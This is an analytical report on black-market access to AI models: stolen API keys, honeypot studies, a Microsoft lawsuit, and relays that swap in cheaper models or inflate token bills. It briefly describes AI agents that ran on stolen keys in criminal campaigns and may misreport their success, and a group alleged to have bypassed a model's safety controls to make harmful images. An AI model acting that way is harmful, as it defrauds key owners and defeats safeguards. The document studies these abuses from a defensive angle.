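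Small companies sometimes report very large bills. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone used its API key to run up $82,314 in about two days. Daily spending rose almost 7,000-fold; the article's figure of 455-fold compares two days with a month. By early March the company had asked Google for relief without success. If Google later reduced the bill, a total based on the original invoice would overstate the company's loss.

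| Victim | Value at official prices | Period | Average per day | Months of a $60 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in the Jet Night case | Nearly $1,000,000 | Uncertain | Uncertain | About 16,700 |
| METR | About $600,000 | Three weeks | About $28,600 | 10,000 |
| Company in Mexico | $82,314 | About two days | About $41,200 | About 1,370 |

These cases became public largely because of their size, so researchers could learn very little about a typical stolen key by averaging them. Google's figures of $100,000 a day and $1 million in total have the same problem, since they describe its worst cases. To estimate the total value of stolen access, researchers would need to know how many thefts occur and how large the ordinary ones are.

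A victim's logs have one big advantage over an advertisement because, if complete, they record when each call took place and which model answered it. This is close to what a scrape of a reseller's channel lacks, though it covers only one victim's share of the reseller's supply.

### Decoys and planted keys

Security companies also collect evidence from honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users. In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoys that looked like poorly protected AI systems, an average of 972 a day according to Techzine. The researchers named the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar and concluded that it had three connected parts: one searched for exposed systems, another tested them, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers.

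The marketplace charged 40% to 60% less than the official prices. A percentage discount is much more informative than Jet Night's flat fee because it links the reseller's revenue to the victims' bills. If customers used $1 million worth of access, all of it stolen, they would have paid between $400,000 and $600,000. Researchers would still need to know how much customers used, which they can't work out from a count of attack sessions.

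A session is one contact with a decoy. A single program can produce thousands, and a company that sets up more decoys will probably record more sessions. Pillar also found a separate campaign, apparently by a different group, looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol. By the end of January, that campaign accounted for 60% of attack traffic. If the 35,000 sessions included it at that share throughout, 14,000 would be left for the marketplace and everyone else. The share was probably lower earlier on, but the total clearly doesn't measure the marketplace's size.

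Pillar attributed the operation to a person using an alias. The marketplace's control panel displayed a greeting with that alias, which is good evidence of the name its operator used. The site also shared name servers and email settings with another service, but shared name servers are weaker evidence because unrelated customers of the same internet company can have the same ones.

Neither clue proves that the people attacking the decoys were supplying the marketplace. The more relevant evidence is that systems linked to the marketplace tested the decoys. Morin describes the attribution as clear but adds no new evidence. The attribution would be more convincing if researchers bought access from the marketplace and saw their own requests arrive at a decoy.

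Amazon's decoys revealed a use of stolen keys that may involve no sale. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the decoys captured requests from AI agents running on ARTEX, a free tool for security testing. The requests included the agents' working notes on criminal campaigns. In the largest campaign, according to Heaton, the agents ran on stolen AI keys while searching for more. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Pirater pour survivre*, also reports that the thieves used the keys to run their own agents.

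Counting advertisements would miss these keys and so understate the theft. The victims' bills would look much the same as if the thieves had sold the access, so adding up bills would overstate the resale trade. Some advertisements offer tools that run on stolen AI keys rather than the keys themselves, such as one Bitsight found for a hacking tool.

In their notes, the agents also graded each key by whether it worked and what it could reach, and they gave a low value to any key that had been public for more than 30 days. Advertisements for finished subscriptions seldom include such judgements, because the customers never see the keys.

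Still, these notes are better evidence of what attackers attempted than of what they achieved. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that the notes came from decoys, not from an investigation at a victim. GameBusiness.jp's *AI攻撃エージェントの「作業メモ」をAmazonのハニーポットが捕捉* (2026) reports that the attackers also tried to forge identity checks and failed. AI agents can misreport their success, so researchers would need to confirm any thefts the notes describe with the owners of the keys.

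Researchers can also plant real keys and watch what happens to them. Heaton describes a study in which Stony Brook University researchers left working keys in 300 decoy software packages. A bot tested one of the Amazon cloud keys in less than eight seconds. The OpenAI keys went unused for weeks, and then someone spent the balance in under 24 hours. The researchers think someone had checked the keys, resold them, and held them until a buyer was ready. That is plausible, but a thief saving keys for personal use would leave the same pattern.

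Planted keys avoid some of the problems with victims' reports. The researchers know when each key became available, they can treat any outside use as unauthorised, and a prepaid balance limits the cost. But the researchers don't know how closely thieves watch the places where other owners leave keys, so the results can't easily be scaled up to the whole trade.

Criminals give some stolen access away for free. On 2 August 2026, someone released data on Telegram that malware had taken from 5,871 computers. Okta, a company that provides login services, examined the data and found 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, from 404 of the computers. Login tokens keep a user signed in, and 164 of these had not expired on the day of the release. The number of usable accounts was probably smaller than 164, because one person can have several tokens and an unexpired token may already have stopped working.

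### Following a key to a customer

Measuring how much resold access is stolen requires connecting the victim's key with the reseller's customer. Providers are in a much better position to do this than outside researchers. In December 2024, in federal court in Virginia, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that members had used stolen customer keys to reach its OpenAI service, bypassed the service's safety controls, and supplied the access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

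Microsoft divided the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. In February 2025 it named four of the alleged developers. These were a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft had its own records of the calls, and the court let it seize a website the group used. Scraping advertisements could not have provided the records or the seizure. If the allegations are right, the group belonged to two trades, because its customers got both stolen access and a way around the model's refusals.

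A lawsuit against one group doesn't show what share of the access sold across the market is stolen. Researchers could estimate that share by working with a provider, as Thomas and colleagues did with Twitter. They would buy access from a range of resellers and send harmless requests containing distinctive text. The provider would find those requests in its logs, identify the accounts billed for them, and ask the owners whether they had authorised the use. The estimate would be the percentage of requests sent through stolen keys.

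The margin of error would be about ten percentage points if the requests were independent, but they probably wouldn't be. One large pool of keys might supply several resellers, and 100 requests through the same five keys provide much less information than 100 requests through 100 different keys. Researchers would also need to repeat the test, because a reseller could use stolen keys one week and paid accounts the next.

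Researchers who bought a subscription would face the usual ethical problem of paying criminals, and every request they ran on a stolen key would add to a victim's bill. Those charges would be small if the test requests were short, and the provider could cancel them, but it could not recover the $60 paid to the reseller.

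## API relays: checking whether buyers receive the advertised model

Outsiders can check relays more thoroughly than any other part of this trade. Many relays publish a price for every model they offer, and anyone with an account can send the same question to a relay and the official API, then compare the answers. When Lin and colleagues bought jailbreak services, the main risk was receiving nothing. A relay nearly always returns an answer, but the customer can't see which model produced it.

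### Why relays exist and where they get their supply

Relays serve people whom the official providers exclude or price out. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. Some customers want answers in bulk to train rival models, a practice called distillation. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* cites a White House memo from April 2026 that described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" used this way. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

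Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. One business can run many relays. In one cluster, over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, or about 13 per relay. Multiplying 13 by 80,000 would suggest about a million customers, but this cluster may not be typical, many people can share an address, and one person can use several.

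Relays can also be legitimate businesses. OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month, according to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token.

The unofficial relays get model access in several ways. *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, describes operators who buy from authorised wholesalers, pool the free credit that providers give to new business accounts, resell an employer's cheap access, or split one membership among 20 customers. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) adds abused free trials and stolen or leaked keys.

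Access may be sold several times before it reaches a customer. Lenhard describes merchants who supply accounts, pools that combine hundreds of accounts, and relays that sell the pooled access to the public. Adding up revenue at every stage would count some money twice. If a pool sells access to a relay for $10 and the relay sells it for $15, the two businesses take in $25, but customers pay only $15.

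Shared memberships can make access very cheap. ChatGPT Plus costs about 140 yuan a month in China, so splitting one membership among 20 people costs 7 yuan each. A relay that charged each person 14 yuan, a tenth of the official price, would double its money. The provider might ban the account, but this involves no stolen keys. Some relays also lose money on purpose to attract customers. 华尔街见闻 reports that the founder of one said he was spending at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a day on subsidies.

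Token brokers supply another kind of discounted access by reselling AI credit that startups have not used. Lenhard found in *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026) that credit marketplaces listed it at 30% to 80% off. Another site advertised a flat 40% off and attributed this to bulk buying, but he doubted that a provider would give anyone except its biggest customers such a large discount.

Lenhard roughly estimates that sellers were offering tens of millions of these credits in total. Like Symantec's total for stolen cards, this figure counts offers, not sales. One broker told him that its account could spend $100,000 a day. That would be more than $36 million a year, so any estimate of the market's size depends heavily on whether this one claim is true.

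### Reading a relay's price list

Lenhard tracked 49 relays, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* (2026) reports that Claude tokens sell for as little as 10% of the usual price, a figure from ChinaTalk, which published Qian's article. Both sources give the lowest prices, so averaging their figures would exaggerate the typical discount.

Price conversions can also introduce errors. One package in Lenhard's article cost 425 yuan for $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is $61, or 1.8 cents per dollar of official usage, a discount of about 98%. The article gives the rate as 13 cents of usage for every dollar spent, which would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. This figure seems to come from dividing 425 yuan by 3,333 dollars without converting the currency, then reading the ratio backwards.

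To work out what a relay charges for a model, a scraper often has to combine the price of credit with a multiplier listed on a different page. The usual relay software deducts credit according to the customer's usage and this multiplier, which the operator sets. If a relay sells $1 of credit for 1 yuan (about 14 cents) and applies a multiplier of 2 to a model, usage officially priced at $1 costs about 28 cents. A scraper that saved only the price of credit would record half the true price.

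### Three relays that academics used

*Real Money, Fake Models* began with relays that appeared in academic work. The researchers took 2,113 papers with public code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used commercial or similar model APIs, of which 21 used at least one unofficial relay. They then searched GitHub for the relays' addresses, which led them to more projects and relays, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They ended up with 17 relays and 187 papers.

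The researchers chose three of these relays, which they call A, E and H, because all three were popular and publicly accessible and offered the models they wanted to test. They tested eight models on each relay, giving 24 combinations of relay and model. The sample was not random, and it is weak evidence about relays that academics don't use.

To identify the models, the researchers used a fingerprinting program. It sends a set of questions, compares the answers with those of 60 known models, and reports the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers differed unusually from that model's reference answers.

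| Relay | Price compared with official | Different model identified | Average fall in accuracy, maths and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full price for GPT models, mostly less for others | 5 of 8 | 9.8 points |
| E | Nearly 30% less for six of eight models | 2 of 8 | 2.6 points |
| H | 9% more for six of eight models | 4 of 8 | 6.5 points |

Relay E performed best, but it was given an advantage. It sold several grades of access, including some it labelled unstable or degraded, and the researchers chose the one it labelled official.

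The program was fairly reliable in a test on six services that the researchers built themselves. It raised a false alarm 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain 11 failures. But the failures were of different kinds:

| Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|
| A small model from another developer | 4 |
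| An older version, or one without extended reasoning | 3 |
| A newer or larger model from the same family | 4 |

The first two groups are what one would expect from a relay trying to save money. The third is harder to explain, because the buyer may have received a better model than the one advertised. Relay A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers matched those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google charged three times as much for input to 2.5 Flash as to 2.0 Flash, and six times as much for output, according to the researchers' price table, although they call this a premium price for a cheaper model.

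Some of the matches in the first group are also doubtful. The model sold as GPT-5 on relays A and E most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small free model, but accuracy on a difficult mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Another small model scored 3% when the researchers ran it on the same test, so a model of that size is very unlikely to come close to GPT-5. The fingerprinting program always returns the closest of its 60 models, so these results are better evidence that the relays differed in some way from the official service than that they were using GLM.

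Performance sometimes fell sharply even when the program identified the right model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three relays. The researchers suggest that the relays may have reduced the model's reasoning to save money. But accuracy fell by a similar amount on all three, between 46.5 and 47.2 points. A common supplier, or a shared fault in how the relays handled the test's settings, might explain this better than three separate decisions to cut costs.

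The researchers also tested whether higher prices went with smaller falls in accuracy, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.49). They say this refutes the idea that expensive relays are more faithful. That conclusion is too strong because they had only three relays, and 21 of the 24 prices were between roughly half and 1.09 times the official price. The other three prices, at five to seven times the official price, heavily influenced the result. The study shows that paying more did not guarantee the right model, but it can't show whether half-price relays are generally worse than full-price ones.

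### Twenty relays at different prices

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, examined that question more directly. In October 2026 they tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, or both. For each relay they calculated a price ratio,

P = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

where each r is the relay's price divided by the official price, for input and output on each of the two models. They classed a relay as low-price if P was below 0.95, same-price from 0.95 to 1.05, and higher-price above 1.05. Ten relays were low-price, nine were same-price and one was higher-price. Because P is an average, a relay that charged half price for one model and full price for the other would have a ratio of 0.75 and count as low-price for both.

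Wu and colleagues found candidate relays by asking chatbots for recommendations, reading community lists and searching the web in English. Most had to have an English interface, accept cards or PayPal, and require a deposit of no more than $15. These rules exclude many of the Chinese relays that Lenhard describes, as well as sellers who take only cryptocurrency. The team also added relays after seeing the results of a pilot on four cheap ones. Because the sample was not random, the percentages below, which cover 20 relays, can't be used to estimate how common the problems are across the market.

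For each model, the team chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official API. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official figure by more than chance would readily explain. If the gap was at least 20 points, they accepted somewhat weaker statistical evidence.

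Seven of the ten low-price relays failed the check, compared with two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Price was a poor guide to any particular relay, since three cheap ones passed and two at the official price failed. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. Another relay's accuracy on Astra was less than six percentage points below the official figure, but it counted equally as a failure.

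A low score does not prove that a relay substituted another model. One of the two same-price relays that failed appeared to add instructions for a coding assistant to every request, which could have changed the answers. In an early pilot, the official Opus model answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, but six of 40 when told to refuse if it did not know the answer.

A good score also doesn't rule out substitution. Wu and colleagues simulated relays that replaced some official answers with those of a cheaper model. Their test always detected a relay that replaced a quarter of Opus answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, but it detected only 4% of relays that replaced a quarter of Astra answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a more closely related model. Both figures are optimistic because the team had used the same cheaper models to choose the questions.

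The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time, and two failed only the second. One same-price relay could easily have seemed reliable after the first test, when it scored slightly above the official accuracy on Astra, but in the second test it scored 25 points below. Some of its answers wrongly stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. This suggests that the relay was sending some requests to an older model.

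### Tool permissions and bills

An AI model can return a tool call, which is a request for the customer's software to do something, such as run a search. Wu and colleagues told the models not to use tools, but four relays returned 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one relay. The official APIs returned none. The researchers did not run any of the calls, and no relay returned any in the second round. They also checked 3,332 answers about code and software installation for malicious additions and confirmed none. This is reassuring for simple requests, but a relay could still tamper selectively, targeting only long sessions or particular customers.

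The evidence of billing problems was more persuasive because the team could compare identical requests. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. For one short question, the official API reported 36 input tokens, while one low-price relay reported 4,418, including 4,224 at the reduced rate for text the provider had recently processed. The relay may have added a long hidden instruction or inflated the count.

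At that relay's prices, the extra tokens made the input about 17 times as expensive. A whole request with an answer of the study's average length would cost about 83% more. The increase would be much smaller for a long request, since 4,400 extra tokens add about 4% to an input of 100,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues could also check account balances at six relays, including the one that charged for thousands of unexplained tokens. All six charged exactly what their reported usage and listed prices implied, so customers who checked only the price per token would have found nothing wrong at any of them.

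### The effective price

A discount is worth less if the relay delivers the advertised model only part of the time. Let P be the relay's price as a share of the official price, and s the share of paid usage that it delivers as described. The effective price is

E = P / s

If a relay charges half the official price but delivers only 40% of usage as described, the effective price is 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times the official price, so the customer pays 25% more for each unit of the advertised model. A half-price relay must deliver more than half of its usage as described to save the customer money. A relay that charges 3% of the official price needs to deliver only more than 3%, so the cheapest relays could use a different model for most of their answers and still be good value by this measure.

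The difficulty is estimating s. Suppose the official model answers a proportion h of test questions correctly, a substitute answers c, and the relay answers g. If the relay sends a share s of requests to the official model and the rest to the substitute, then g = sh + (1 − s)c, which gives

s = (g − c) / (h − c)

One relay in Wu and colleagues' study charged half the official price and answered 71% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 97% for the official API. The table shows how the result depends on the substitute model, assuming substitution caused the whole gap.

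| Substitute's accuracy | Share delivered as described | Effective price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 30% | 1.64 |

The same test scores are therefore consistent with a saving of 32% or an overcharge of 64%. To narrow the range, researchers would need to identify the substitute model or estimate the share of substituted requests in another way. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that estimates this share, and evaluates the test on mixtures where the true share is known.

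The formula treats substituted answers as worthless, although a cheaper model may answer many questions well. If v is the value of a substitute's answer relative to the official model's, the effective price becomes P / (s + (1 − s)v). With v at 0.1, the effective price in the first example falls from 1.25 to about 1.09. But v can be negative, because a customer who can't tell which answers are genuine may rely on a bad one.

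The formula also leaves out extra tokens on the bill. A relay that charged half the official price per token but billed for 83% more tokens would cost 0.91 times the official price, even if every answer came from the right model. Customers may also lose their deposits if a relay closes. Four of the 17 relays in *Real Money, Fake Models* had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

Relays also put customers' privacy at risk because they can read everything their customers send. Sharing provider accounts creates a further risk. Sun and colleagues tested five free programs for running relays and found that one customer could learn whether another customer on the same account had already sent a particular text.

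The official price is a useful comparison only for people who can pay it. A customer in a blocked region might reasonably accept an effective price of 1.25 if the alternative is no access to the model. For that customer, a better comparison would be another relay or the best model available locally.
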